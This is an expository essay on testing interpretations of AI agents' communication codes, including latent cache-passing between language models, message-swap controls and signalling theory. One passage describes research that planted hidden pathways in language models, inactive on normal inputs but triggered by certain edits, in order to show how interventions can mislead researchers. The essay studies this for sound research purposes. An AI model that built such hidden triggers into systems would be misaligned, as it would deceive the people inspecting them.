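- An *embedding* is the list of numbers that a model uses for a word, or part of a word, when it begins to process a text. A sender that is 70 percent inclined to write "cat" and 30 percent inclined to write "dog" can send a mixture of the two embeddings in those proportions. This is a probability-weighted embedding.
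- A *hidden state* is the list of numbers that one layer of the model passes to the next for each word. It reflects the earlier text as well as the word itself.
- A *key-value cache* is the model's stored record of the text so far. For each word and layer it holds a key, which helps the model judge how relevant that word is to the next step, and a value, which is the information the model then draws on. A receiver that gets the sender's cache can carry on as if it had read the sender's text.

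In a latent message, the sender passes on hidden states instead of text, so it doesn't have to write out its results and the receiver doesn't have to read them. Liu estimates that a word or word part conveys at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state can hold more than 40,000. But this capacity doesn't show that the receiver uses the information, and people can't read these vectors or easily divide them into signs.

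Developers usually judge such systems by whether the receiver gets more answers right. But the score can rise for reasons unrelated to what the sender found out. For example, the receiver may benefit from extra computation, or the program connecting the two models may improve the receiver's answers regardless of the message.

Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, tested Cache-to-Cache (C2C), a system that converts one model's cache for use by another. Connecting the models raised the receiver's accuracy on a set of science questions by 15.44 points. When each message came from an unrelated question, accuracy fell by only 0.42 points, so the receiver kept almost all of the gain. A more capable sender hardly helped either. On a general-knowledge test, the receiver's score changed by 3.5 points across senders whose own scores differed by almost 30.

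### Four messages for one question

In July 2026, Zhang and Emu, in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, set out a fuller version of this check. They studied LatentMAS, a system in which copies of one language model work in sequence and pass on their caches. The last copy, the receiver, answered every question under four conditions:

1. It got no message.
2. It got a message that the sender had produced for another question of about the same length.
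3. It got a message that it had produced itself, from the right question and with the same amount of computation.
4. It got the real message.

Comparing the real message with no message gives the total effect on accuracy. Comparing the other question's message with no message shows how much of that effect comes from receiving any message of this kind. The difference between the real message and the other question's message is the rest of the effect, which is due to content specific to the question. Comparing the real message with the self-generated one shows whether a separate sender added anything.

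Zhang and Emu also measured how far a swap changed the receiver's predictions, even if its final answer stayed the same. Their causal influence of communication is

CIC = average of *D*(*P*<sub>real</sub>, *P*<sub>other</sub>)

where *P*<sub>real</sub> and *P*<sub>other</sub> are the probabilities that the receiver gives to its possible next words with the real message and with the other question's message. The average is over all the questions. *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

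*D*(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log<sub>2</sub>(*P* ÷ *M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log<sub>2</sub>(*Q* ÷ *M*)

where *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*. In bits, it runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with nothing in common. If the receiver gives "yes" a 90 percent chance with the real message and 10 percent with the other one, and "no" the rest, the divergence is 0.53. (Lowe and colleagues had used an earlier measure with the same name, which tried every symbol the sender could have sent. Nobody can try every possible vector.)

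A high CIC shows only that the receiver reacted to the message. The reaction may have made it less accurate, so the effects on accuracy have to be measured separately. The table gives these effects in percentage points for two sizes of the Qwen3 model.

| Questions | Model | Total effect | From any message | From the right message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
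| School arithmetic | 8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Science | 4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| Science | 8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| Competition mathematics | 4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Competition mathematics | 8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

On school arithmetic, having a message in its cache lowered the smaller model's score by about six points, and the right content restored most of them, so the total effect was almost zero. Messages raised the larger model's score on competition mathematics by ten points, but about eight of these came even when the message was about a different problem.

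The samples were small. The larger model answered only 40 competition problems, so ten points is four problems, and the content effect of 1.88 points could easily be zero. On those 40 problems, the real message beat both the self-generated message and no message by ten points. It is hard to explain why the sender's message about the wrong problem added eight points when the receiver's own message about the right problem added nothing. This may be chance, or the sender's messages may help in some way that has little to do with their content.

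### When any message will do

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) ran a larger audit in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, with 500 questions per test, each answered in five separate runs. On medical exam questions, the larger Qwen3 model scored 64.2 percent with no message, 75.2 percent with the real message and 74.8 percent with a message from another question. Nearly all of the 11-point gain came from having a message at all.

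Much of that gain may have come from formatting. With no message, the scoring program couldn't extract an answer from 554 of the model's 2,500 responses, and it marked them wrong. With the real message, this happened with only 34. When the program could extract an answer, the model was right about 82 percent of the time with no message and 76 percent with the real one. The other responses may have been to harder questions, so this doesn't prove that the message made the model's reasoning worse. But a cache from any medical question could have shown the model how to format its answer.

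On school arithmetic and science questions, Cheng and colleagues found that swapping messages made little difference to any Qwen3 model. They could rule out an effect as large as 2.8 points, the average gain over text messages reported for LatentMAS. The smallest model did have a real advantage of 1.5 points on school arithmetic when it received the right message. Zhang and Emu estimated 5.2 points for a model of the same size, but from 300 trials instead of 2,500, so the lower figure is probably closer to the truth.

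### What three channels carried

A receiver that can solve a problem alone may not need a message, even one that contains the answer. Cheng and colleagues therefore made up facts that only the sender saw. Each example had four invented names, each paired with an invented signal word. The question gave one of the words and asked which name, labelled A to D, went with it. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

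This test covered three systems. LatentMAS passes on the whole cache, KVComm passes on the cache from 11 of the model's 36 layers, and C2C converts a different model's cache. The table gives the receiver's accuracy, averaged over three runs of 500 questions.

| System | Real message | Message from another example | Message without the needed facts | All numbers set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
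| LatentMAS | 100% | 11% | 24% | 2% |
| KVComm | 32% | 23% | 24% | 24% |
| C2C | 23% | 23% | 21% | 6% |

LatentMAS passed on the facts perfectly, although swaps had made almost no difference on ordinary questions. A message may therefore contain a lot of information that the receiver doesn't need, even if swapping it has no effect. KVComm passed on a little. C2C passed on nothing that Cheng and colleagues could detect, which agrees with what Wu and colleagues found for a different pair of models. If Cheng's team had compared the real message only with zeros, C2C would have looked useful, with 23 percent for the real message and 6 percent for zeros.

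When the receiver was given a message from another example, LatentMAS did worse than guessing because the receiver followed that message. It gave the letter that was correct for the other example in about 64 percent of cases, compared with 21 to 23 percent when the message lacked the needed facts. This is strong evidence that the receiver used the message's content. It doesn't show whether the message conveyed the names and signal words or just a letter, because the sender was also given the question and could have worked out the answer.

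A latent channel can also be built so that the message's content affects answers to ordinary questions. In Wu and colleagues' own system, the sender drafts an answer and passes on the part of its cache that it formed while drafting. On the general-knowledge test, a very small receiver scored 37 percent alone, 78 percent with the right message and 36 percent with a message from another question.

### A sender's fact replaced

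In October 2026, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues went further in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* by changing a single fact. A diffusion language model starts with a text full of blanks and fills and revises them over several passes, instead of writing from left to right. The sender compressed its half-finished state into four vectors of 128 numbers each, which the receiver took as input while working on its own answer.

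This was not an emergent code. Gazzaev and colleagues left the language models unchanged but trained the parts that wrote and read the messages, using the right answers as a guide. They tried three tasks:

| Task | No message | Matched message | Message from another example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a chain of invented facts split between two agents | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% |
| Request a code from an agent that has the table | 9.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
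| Answer science questions with one supporting fact per agent | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% |

For the chains of facts, the experimenters used 1,000 new pairs of examples. In each pair, the receiver saw the same text and only one of the sender's facts differed. When they replaced the sender's fact with the other version, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4 percent of cases and named the substituted target in 72.9 percent. In the other 16.5 percent, it changed to a wrong answer, so the message affected the receiver without leading it to the substituted target.

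The figure of 72.9 percent appears twice, probably because of the design. Replacing the fact turns one example of a pair into the other, so naming the substituted target is the same as answering the other example correctly, not a second, independent success. The 89.4 percent figure provides the extra information.

On the science questions, which are closer to ordinary use, the receiver scored 8.2 points higher with the right message than with no message, and 25.8 points lower with the wrong one. The 34-point gap between right and wrong messages shows how strongly the receiver reacted to the content, but most of it comes from the harm done by the wrong message. The matched result in the table comes from messages exchanged over four rounds. A single message sent just before the final answer did better, at 87.8 percent, perhaps because the sender had by then worked out what its own fact implied.

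### Predicting the result of a swap

Gazzaev and colleagues could predict the substituted answers without translating any vectors, because they knew which fact they had given the sender and therefore what the receiver should say if that fact reached it. The same is true of Cheng and colleagues' swaps. These experiments show that the receiver used the content of the message, but they don't test a reading, because nobody had to say what the messages meant.

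A swap becomes a test when the prediction comes from the reading:

1. Fix the reading.
2. Choose held-out messages. Show a reader each message and the receiver's question, but not where the message came from.
3. Have the reader write down what the receiver will do. The most useful cases are those in which a rival reading predicts something else and the receiver would do something else with no message.
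4. Deliver the messages and count how many predictions come true.
5. Make the same count for the rival reading, or for the original reading with its values shuffled.

The test should also include swaps between messages that have the same meaning under the proposed reading, which should leave the receiver's response unchanged. Without these swaps, a reading could get credit for predicting a change in response when almost any new message would have caused one.

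The science questions show why it matters to test a rival reading. Suppose someone claims that the four vectors convey the sender's scientific fact. During training, Gazzaev and colleagues encouraged the messages to preserve the label of the correct answer, one of eight, so the messages might convey only that label. Both readings predict lower accuracy after a swap, but they predict different mistakes. If the message conveys a label, the receiver should often choose the label that was right for the question the message came from. If it conveys a fact about, say, volcanoes, the receiver's mistakes on a question about digestion should show no such pattern. Gazzaev and colleagues report the fall in accuracy, but not which wrong labels the receiver chose.

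Replacing a whole message tests the reading of that message. In a code of discrete symbols, the experimenter can also test the reading of an individual sign by changing only that symbol and predicting a single change in what the receiver does. In one of Talebirad's runs, the sender's notebook listed A as red and C as blue, so replacing A with C should make the receiver pick a blue object instead of a red one.

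Researchers who study the inside of neural networks use a similar test, the interchange intervention. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) explain it in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone claims that one part of its internal state holds the sum of the first two. The experimenter runs the network on 1 + 2 + 5, but replaces that part with the same part from a run on 4 + 4 + 1. If the claim is right, the network should answer 8 + 5 = 13. The score is the share of new cases in which the network gives the predicted answer.

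Free adjustment is a problem here too, because researchers often train a program to find the part of the state that gives the predicted answers. Grant and colleagues cite an argument that, under certain assumptions, a flexible enough program could make any explanation fit a network.

### Edits unlike anything the receiver has seen

Lowe and colleagues warned in 2019 against testing communication by blanking out the messages, because a neural network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the messages contained nothing useful. In Cheng and colleagues' results, the model Mistral-Nemo scored 79 percent on school arithmetic with the real message, 80 percent with a message from another question, and about 1 percent with a message of zeros. An experimenter who tried only the zeros would have wrongly concluded that the model needed the real message.

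Replacing a message with random numbers is no safer. Cheng and colleagues gave the larger Qwen3 model random caches with the same average and spread as the real ones. Its accuracy on school arithmetic fell to almost nothing, although it scored 93 percent with no message. Whole messages from other examples are much better controls because the sender produced them. But pairing a real message with the wrong question can still give the receiver an unfamiliar input, unless its training included such mismatches, as it did in Wu and colleagues' system.

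Altering part of a message is riskier than replacing all of it. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose natural states all lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the circle's edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. Some departures from the natural states are harmless because they don't affect the rest of the network, but others set off processes that never occur in normal use.

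Discrete codes have the same problem. The receiver in Talebirad's run had learned a list of whole messages. If the experimenter's change produced a message not on the list, the receiver might pick an object at random, even though the sender used A and C exactly as described in its notebook. The experimenter should therefore check whether the sender ever sends the altered message.

An edit to a model's internal state can produce the predicted answer for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all the normal test sentences, but some edits switched them on. Liu and Chen then turned the pathways off to identify which successful edits had depended on them.

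Discarding edited states that are far from the natural ones is not enough. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of distance did worse than guessing at identifying the edits that had worked through a planted pathway, because these edits tended to be closer to natural states than the others. Liu and Chen had more success by forcing later parts of the network back into their normal range and checking whether the answer stayed the same. This check was unreliable when every unit had stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

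The danger was greatest when a program searched for an edit that would give the desired answer. In the "he" or "she" task, when planted pathways pushed individual units out of their normal range, 81 to 100 percent of the successful edits found by one such search relied mainly on those pathways. In ordinary GPT-2 and Pythia models, with nothing planted, at most 0.8 percent of successful edits showed signs of this problem. But when Liu and Chen barred the search from the part of an ordinary Qwen2.5 model's state that seemed to carry the real information, it still found edits that worked. About 30 percent of its successful edits on a grammar task depended on abnormal activity later in the network.

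Liu and Chen edited states inside a single model, but latent messages consist of the same kind of numbers. An experimenter testing a reading of them should therefore not search for an edit that makes the prediction come true. It is safer to deliver a natural message that, according to the reading, differs from the original in just one respect.

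## Meaning without a community of speakers

A Mycenaean clerk who wrote *ti-ri-po* beside a jar with no legs would have made a mistake, because the people around him used the word for a three-legged vessel. A reading of Linear B is right when it recovers that shared usage. Two agents trained only with each other have no usage beyond their own, so it isn't obvious what would make a reading of their code right.

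### Two parties are enough

David Lewis, whose work underlies the referential game, argued in *Convention* (1969) that two parties are enough to give a signal meaning. *David Lewis on Convention*, by Lepore and Stone, explains his account with Longfellow's poem about Paul Revere. The sexton of a Boston church knows whether British troops are coming by land or by sea, and Revere has to prepare the right defence. The sexton can signal to him only by hanging lanterns in the belfry. One lantern for land and two for sea will work, and so will the opposite, if both men follow the same plan. Neither man can then do better by changing only his own behaviour. One lantern means "land" only because each man expects the other to treat it that way.

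Lewis's definition of a convention asks a lot of the people who follow it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), they must all expect one another to conform, prefer to conform if the others do, and know that everyone else knows this. A small neural network knows nothing of the kind. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, showed that trial and error can take the place of this knowledge. Applied to the lanterns, his model works as follows:

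1. The sexton has one urn for land and one for sea. Each contains a ball for one lantern and a ball for two. He draws from the urn that matches the attack and hangs that number of lanterns.
2. Revere has an urn for each signal, with a ball for the land defence and a ball for the sea defence. He draws from the urn that matches the lanterns he sees.
3. Each man puts his ball back. If the defence was right, he also adds another ball of the same kind.

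When the two attacks are equally likely, this process ends in a perfect code with probability one, and which of the two codes it ends in is a matter of chance.

Skyrms measures a signal's information by how far it changes the probabilities. For each state of the world, the change is

log<sub>2</sub>(*P*(state given the signal) ÷ *P*(state))

At the start, one lantern is equally likely in either attack, so the result is 0 bits. Suppose the attack comes by land in the first round, the sexton hangs one lantern, and Revere defends the land. Two of the three balls in the land urn now stand for one lantern, and one of the two in the sea urn does. One lantern therefore raises the probability of a land attack from 1/2 to 4/7, a change of 0.19 bits. Once the code is perfect, one lantern makes a land attack certain, and the change is log<sub>2</sub>(1 ÷ 0.5) = 1 bit.

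The lanterns also carry information about what Revere will do. A reading could therefore be right about the state, the act or both. Lepore and Stone point out that Lewis's theory gives no way to decide whether one lantern means "the British are coming by land" or "prepare the land defences".

Skyrms adds that both kinds of information can be at their maximum while the receiver always does the wrong thing. If Revere defended the coast whenever the sexton signalled a land attack, an observer could infer both the attack and the defence from the lanterns, but Boston would fall. Skyrms says a signal transmits information perfectly only if the receiver acts as he would have if he had seen the state himself.

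### Agents that succeed while using signals differently

The sexton always signals and Revere always acts, whereas speakers of a language take turns. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues studied agents that swap roles but can't see what their partners are doing. In each round, the sender saw a red or a green light and sent a signal. The receiver, in a separate environment, opened or closed a switch. Both got the same reward, 1 if the action was right for the light and −1 if it was wrong. No agent knew in advance which action went with which light.

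Each agent kept a running total of the reward from each signal, with separate totals for each light when it was the sender and for each action when it was the receiver. It invented a new signal when it had none that suited the light, and forgot any signal it had not used in its last 20 rounds. The agents played 10,000 rounds, then the experimenters changed who played with whom and ran another 10,000. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

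Besides the reward, they measured how often the sender's *intent* was met, meaning that the receiver took the action the sender would have taken if it had received the same signal. A *successful misunderstanding* is a round that earns a reward even though the sender's intent was not met.

Here is how one can arise. Suppose that red calls for opening the switch and green for closing it.

| | Red light | Green light | On receiving *x* | On receiving *y* |
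|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Sends *x* | Sends *y* | Closes | Opens |
| Agent B | Sends *y* | Sends *x* | Opens | Closes |

Every round succeeds, whichever agent sends. But if A received its own signal for red, it would close the switch. It never discovers this because it can't see what B does. In effect, there is one code from A to B and another from B to A. Each code could have turned out either way, so we expect the two to match in about half of all pairs of agents.

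The results fit this explanation well. The table gives the average reward and the share of rounds in which the sender's intent was met, at the end of each phase.

| First phase | Reward | Intent met | Second phase | Reward | Intent met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 1.00 | 49% | A third joins | 0.80 | 70% |
| Three agents, all pairs play | 0.99 | 98% | A fourth joins | 0.99 | 99% |
| Three agents, one pair never plays | 0.99 | 50% | All pairs play | 0.71 | 69% |

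In 40 percent of the two-agent runs, the sender's intent was always or nearly always met, and in another 40 percent it was never or hardly ever met. Yet every pair coordinated perfectly, using about two signals.

Three agents that all play with one another can't sustain such a mismatch. A has to understand both B and C, so B and C must send signals the same way. B has to understand both A and C, so A and C must also send the same way, and all three share one code. But if A and B never play each other, they hear only from C, and nothing forces C to send the way they do. Kondylidis and colleagues got much the same result with four agents in two groups of two, where about half the runs ended in successful misunderstandings. They also tried unequal rewards and a game with three lights and three actions, and report that agents were still sure to share a code if there were at least three of them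 and every pair played.

When the separated pair met, the agents in mismatched groups hardly learned from their failures. If A and B fail every time and the other two pairs always succeed, their group's average reward is (1 + 1 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33. If the other half of the groups average 1, the overall average would be 0.67, close to the 0.71 in the experiment.

Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that agents with mismatched codes can't adapt to new partners, but the agents' learning rule may be part of the reason. The agents stopped exploring after 5,000 rounds, and by the time they met new partners they had built up large totals in favour of their old habits. Agents that kept exploring might have repaired the mismatch.

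"Misunderstanding" may also be the wrong word. A Dane and a Swede who each speak their own language and understand the other's do not misunderstand each other. It would be a mistake, though, to assume that A acts on a signal the way it expects B to.

A reader of the code could easily make that mistake, so the sender and the receiver may need separate readings. The sender's reading would give what it has seen when it produces a signal, and the receiver's would give what it does in response. If agents swap roles, each may need both readings. A researcher can check whether it does by letting an agent play with a copy of itself. In the example, A would send *x* for red and its copy would close the switch, so the two would fail in every round.

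### Translating by matching beliefs

In 2017 Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein proposed, in *Translating Neuralese*, that an agent's message and an English phrase mean the same thing if they would give a listener the same beliefs about what the sender has seen. Their method works in three steps:

1. Use records of the agents' games to calculate how probable each state is, given the message.
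2. Do the same for English phrases, using records of people playing the same game.
3. Choose the phrase whose probabilities are closest to the message's.

The difference between the probabilities is

Σ *P*(state given the message) × log(*P*(state given the message) ÷ *P*(state given the phrase))

This is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The method averages it over the situations in which the agent is likely to use the message.

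Andreas, Dragan and Klein chose to judge a translation by the listener's beliefs rather than actions, because a translation can produce the right action by giving the listener a false belief. They imagine one language with a name for every shape and another that can only describe a shape's sides as "few" or "many". The listener has to pull a lever to show whether a shape is large or small. To get a speaker of the second language to pull the right lever for a certain hexagon, a translator would have to falsely call it "few".

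They also proved that matching beliefs can't reduce the listener's success by much if the match is close. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the average difference in beliefs is at most *D* (measured with natural logarithms), a listener who chooses the best action given the translation loses at most √(2*D*) on average. With *D* = 0.02, the loss could be as large as 0.2, so the guarantee is useful only for very good translations.

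The method helped a little with a difficult game in which two cars had to avoid colliding. A listener read a translated message and then had to guess which of two situations the agent had been in.

| Message | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Phrase chosen at random | 50% |
| Phrase that goes most often with the agent's message | 45% |
| Phrase that produces the closest beliefs | 57% |
| Original message from a human player | 77% |

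The listener was a program that imitated people and agreed with their judgements 77 percent of the time on this game.

*Successful Misunderstandings* exposes a weakness in the method of *Translating Neuralese*, which assumes that both players produce and respond to messages in the same way. In the pair described above, A sends *x* for red and B sends *x* for green. If a researcher pools their messages, *x* goes with red half the time and with green half the time. The researcher would then conclude that *x* conveys nothing about the light, even though the agents never fail.

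Separate dictionaries for A and B would solve this problem. A's dictionary would translate *x* as "red" and B's would translate it as "green", and each translation would also predict what the other agent does. But anyone who wanted to talk to A would have to use B's dictionary, because looking up "red" in A's own dictionary and sending *x* would make A close the switch.

### No related languages and no familiar world

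Specialists can reject a reading of a Maya text if it gives words that no Mayan language could have had. They cannot check a reading of agents' symbols this way, because there is no related language that makes one code more likely than another. Even another training run of the same agents may produce a different code.

All the evidence for a sign's value must come from how the agents use the sign. Researchers can record the agents' messages, and they can also run the same agent again on any object they choose. Chadwick could not do this with Linear B, because he had no way to ask a clerk at Pylos to write "two larger vessels without handles" and check whether the endings were what he expected.

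Decipherers also rely on what they know about the world in which a text was written. The Assyrian translators found Carchemish in roughly the right region, and readers of a seal can reasonably expect a name. Nobody has comparable expectations about what two trained agents will communicate. Their absence matters less than it seems, since an expert's sense of what is plausible can easily mislead, as the Isthmian dispute shows. In a small game, the researcher also has a complete list of the states the sender could have seen, which is better than such expectations. That advantage shrinks when agents work on open-ended tasks. If a sender has just read a thousand files, a full record of its input doesn't show which part its message is about.

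### Telling a mistake from a meaning

Suppose a sender produces *x* for 95 red lights and 5 green ones. The five uses for green might be mistakes, or *x* might mean something slightly different from "red". Chadwick faced a similar choice with the dual ending on the tripod tablet, but he could call it a mistake because he knew from other Greek texts which ending the grammar required.

Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because people who break them disappoint others, who may then blame or distrust them. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that people could maintain a convention of Lewis's kind without treating it as a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this dispute as one about human societies, but what Gilbert thought possible is normal for agents like those of Kondylidis and colleagues. Those agents lose a point when a round fails, but neither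 has broken a rule.

*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) offers a way to call a signal false without appealing to a community. It distinguishes a signal's *informational content*, the probabilities of the states given the signal, from its *functional content*, the states that explain why the sender and receiver keep using it. A state counts as functional content only if it brings both sender and receiver more than they could get without signals.

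One of their examples is a male animal's courtship display. Half of the displays come from high-quality males and half from low-quality ones. A female gets a payoff of 2 for mating with a high-quality male, 0 for mating with a low-quality one, and 1 for refusing. Going by probabilities alone, the display means only that the male is equally likely to be either kind. But females keep responding to it because some of the males are high-quality. Its functional content is therefore "high quality", and it is false when a low-quality male performs it.

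A researcher could use the same idea to investigate the five green lights. If the receiver treated them as red and the pair lost the reward, those uses of *x* did nothing to sustain the code, so they count as errors. If the receiver consistently treated them as green, perhaps because another symbol in the message marked them as green, the researcher should revise the reading of *x*.

This works only for a code that has stabilized, because Shea and colleagues define functional content only at a stable point that learning or selection maintains. The language-model agents in Talebirad's experiments kept reusing old messages for different objects, so their signals probably had no functional content. Signals that the receiver ignores don't have any either. This seems to apply to the agents of Lowe and colleagues, which mostly ignored each other's messages.

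### Concepts without words

The scribe who drew the tripod tablet saw the same handles that we do. Agents may divide up the world differently, as Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents did when they succeeded on random noise. Belief matching can find the human strategy that corresponds to an agent's, even a rare one, but only if one exists. If none does, the method still returns the nearest phrase, and a researcher who looks only at the translation and not at the remaining difference won't notice that the phrase doesn't fit.

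A reading doesn't have to be in English. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, suggests that a signal's content could be a list of the probabilities of each state of the world once the receiver has the signal. He prefers this to Skyrms's list of changes in probability because once a receiver knows the current probabilities, it gains nothing from learning how they changed. With three states, the list might be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. No English word means this, but anyone can use it to make predictions.

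It is also possible to score such a reading. Godfrey-Smith measures its distance from the truth as

−log<sub>2</sub> *P*(actual state given the signal)

If the second state is the actual one, a reading that gave it a probability of 0.5 is at a distance of −log<sub>2</sub> 0.5 = 1 bit. A reading that gave it a probability of 0.9 would be 0.15 bits away. The average distance over many held-out messages would show which of two rival readings predicts the states better.

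The researcher still has to choose the states. If Bouchacourt and Baroni had listed only kinds of object, they would have missed whatever features of the noise their agents used. Message swaps can help correct the list of states, because they show which differences between messages affect the receiver.

### A population as a weak norm

Kondylidis and colleagues suggest forming a team of three agents to detect misunderstandings that a pair can miss. Once all three succeed with one another in every situation, any other agent that succeeds with one of them should share their code. This follows from the reasoning above about three agents, since each member of the team now sends and receives in the same way.

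*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* compares populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents that had to name things. After an average of 100,000 interactions per agent, the paper's measure of conventionality was 91.2, 91.6 and 92.0 percent. Success was lower in the larger populations, falling from 99.0 to 95.9 percent. If most of a large population uses a signal in one way, a researcher has some reason to treat an unusual use as a mistake.

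But this norm is weak, because it consists only of what most agents do. Gilbert describes a social circle that has a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, although few people still send them. Counting the notes would miss the convention, but asking the guests might reveal it. For most trained agents, only the count is available.

*Drawing with Strangers* (2026) reports that larger populations also produce signals that outsiders understand better. The agents communicated by sketching, and the experimenters trained them in groups that never met. Agents from larger groups were better at understanding sketches from other groups. However, a sketch can resemble what it shows, so separate groups may draw a bird in similar ways, whereas groups that use arbitrary symbols have no such reason to choose the same symbol for it.

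### Agents that have learned from human text

Agents built on language models are an intermediate case because they have learned from the writing of a real speaker community. They often build new codes from human words and concepts, which is probably why people could identify many of GPT-4o's flags without seeing its lexicons. Even the code that turned strings of letters into *p* and *w* used base-six arithmetic, which a mathematically minded reader might think to try.

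Human usage also provides a standard for judging whether a message is wrong. If an agent describes a blue flag as "red", its message is false in English. But its partner may have learned from earlier rounds that "red" now means blue, in which case the word's English meaning would not predict how the partner responds. No English speakers are there to object, so the agents can keep using the word this way as long as they are rewarded for it. *Drawing with Strangers* describes a related problem called language drift, in which agents adapt to one another and their messages become harder for outsiders to interpret.

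A researcher can check for such drift by giving the messages to a fresh reader. If the original partner picks the blue flag and the fresh reader picks a red one, the word has acquired a private meaning. Latent messages give the researcher much less to start from because, although the model that produces them learned from human text, no human community has used its internal vectors to communicate.

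## A worked test of a reading of a small agent code

A code for 64 objects is small enough to take through a complete test. The people, agents and results in the example below are fictional, but the arithmetic is exact and the set-up has a real precedent. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) trained agents to exchange symbols about 64 objects, which had three attributes with four possible values each.

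In the example, every object is red, blue, green or purple. It is a circle, square, triangle or star, and its fill is solid, dotted, striped or empty. The sender sees a picture of one object and sends three symbols, each *k*, *m*, *p* or *t*, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible messages, one for each object. The receiver sees four candidates and picks one. A researcher called Ana studies half of the objects, with the sender's message for each, and proposes this reading:

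| Symbol | In first position | In second position | In third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* | Red | Square | Dotted |
| *m* | Blue | Star | Solid |
| *p* | Green | Circle | Empty |
| *t* | Purple | Triangle | Striped |

According to her table, *kpm* means a solid red circle.

### How many readings could pass

Ana could have matched the three positions with the three attributes in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, and the four symbols in each position with four values in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. That makes 6 × 24 × 24 × 24 = 82,944 possible readings of this kind, so many that about 20 of them would fit any two messages even if the sender had paired messages with objects at random.

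Now suppose that Ana's code does have a correct reading of this kind. The other 82,943 readings are wrong, and on average a wrong reading gives the right object for one message in 64. If these successes were independent, the expected number of wrong readings that were right on three held-out messages would be 82,943 ÷ 64<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.32. For four messages it would be about 0.005.

Free adjustment changes these figures substantially. If Ana allows two values for every symbol, each message fits 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 objects, and a wrong reading's chance of including the right object rises to 1 in 8. About 162 wrong readings would then survive three messages, and it would take six messages to bring that number back down to 0.32. The looser rule also raises the number of possible readings to about 13 billion, since each symbol can have any two of the four values. Of these, 531,441 include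 the right value for every symbol, so no held-out message could rule them out. Critics worried about the loose spelling of Linear B for the same reason.

The calculation is also simplified, because it ignores that some wrong readings are nearly right. A table that swaps red and blue but is otherwise correct gives the right object half the time. There are 18 tables with a single swap like this, and on average more than two of them survive three random messages. If we count every near miss exactly, an average of about ten wrong readings survive three random messages and between two and three survive four. It takes ten random messages to reduce the average to 0.02.

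Well-chosen messages are better than random ones at ruling out wrong readings. Four are enough to rule out all of them if they describe, for example, a solid red circle, a dotted blue square, a striped green triangle and a striped red square. The first three fix the values, and the last shows which position gives which attribute. No set of three messages can do both.

### Shannon's unicity distance

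Codebreakers face the same question when they ask how much text they need before only one solution is left. Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), called this amount the *unicity distance* and estimated it as

*U* = *H*(*K*) ÷ *D*

where *H*(*K*) is the key entropy, the number of bits needed to single out one key, and *D* is the redundancy of the language, the number of bits per letter that its regularities make predictable. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another. There are 26! possible keys, which is 88.4 bits. A letter could carry up to 4.7 bits, but in English it carries only about 1.5, so the redundancy is 3.2 bits. The unicity distance is therefore 88.4 ÷ 3.2, or about 28 letters. Shannon reported that 30 letters nearly always have a unique solution, whereas with 20 it is usually easy to find several.

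The expected number of wrong keys that still fit after *N* letters is about 2<sup>*H*(*K*) − *ND*</sup>. Ana's count has the same form. Her 82,944 readings come to 16.3 bits, and a message whose object is known provides 6 bits, since 64 = 2<sup>6</sup>, so the distance is 16.3 ÷ 6 = 2.7 messages. With two values per symbol, a message provides only 3 bits, and the distance doubles.

A codebreaker doesn't have the original text and must rely on the regularities of the language, but Ana can check her table against the objects. She could not test it without them, because if all 64 objects are equally common and come in random order, the messages have no redundancy. Shannon proved that no amount of text narrows down the key in that case.

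Many real problems lie in between. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* simulates one with 100,000 random translators, of which one is correct. Each new message eliminates the translators that turn it into nonsense. If half of all sentences are nonsense, each message eliminates about half of the remaining wrong translators, so only one or so is left after about 17 messages.

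Shannon also applied his formula to disputed solutions. He trusted a solution if the text was considerably longer than the unicity distance, and considered it "highly suspicious" if the text was about the same length or shorter. *A Cryptanalytic Test of the Phaistos Disc as a Protein Sequence* (2026) uses this idea to test whether the disc's 45 signs could stand for the 20 amino acids. There are about 20<sup>45</sup> ways to assign amino acids to the signs (194 bits), and the paper calculates that the disc is too short to single one out. Some stretches can be read as pieces of real proteins, including a woolly mammoth enzyme, but the paper's control predicts that such matches would occur by chance.

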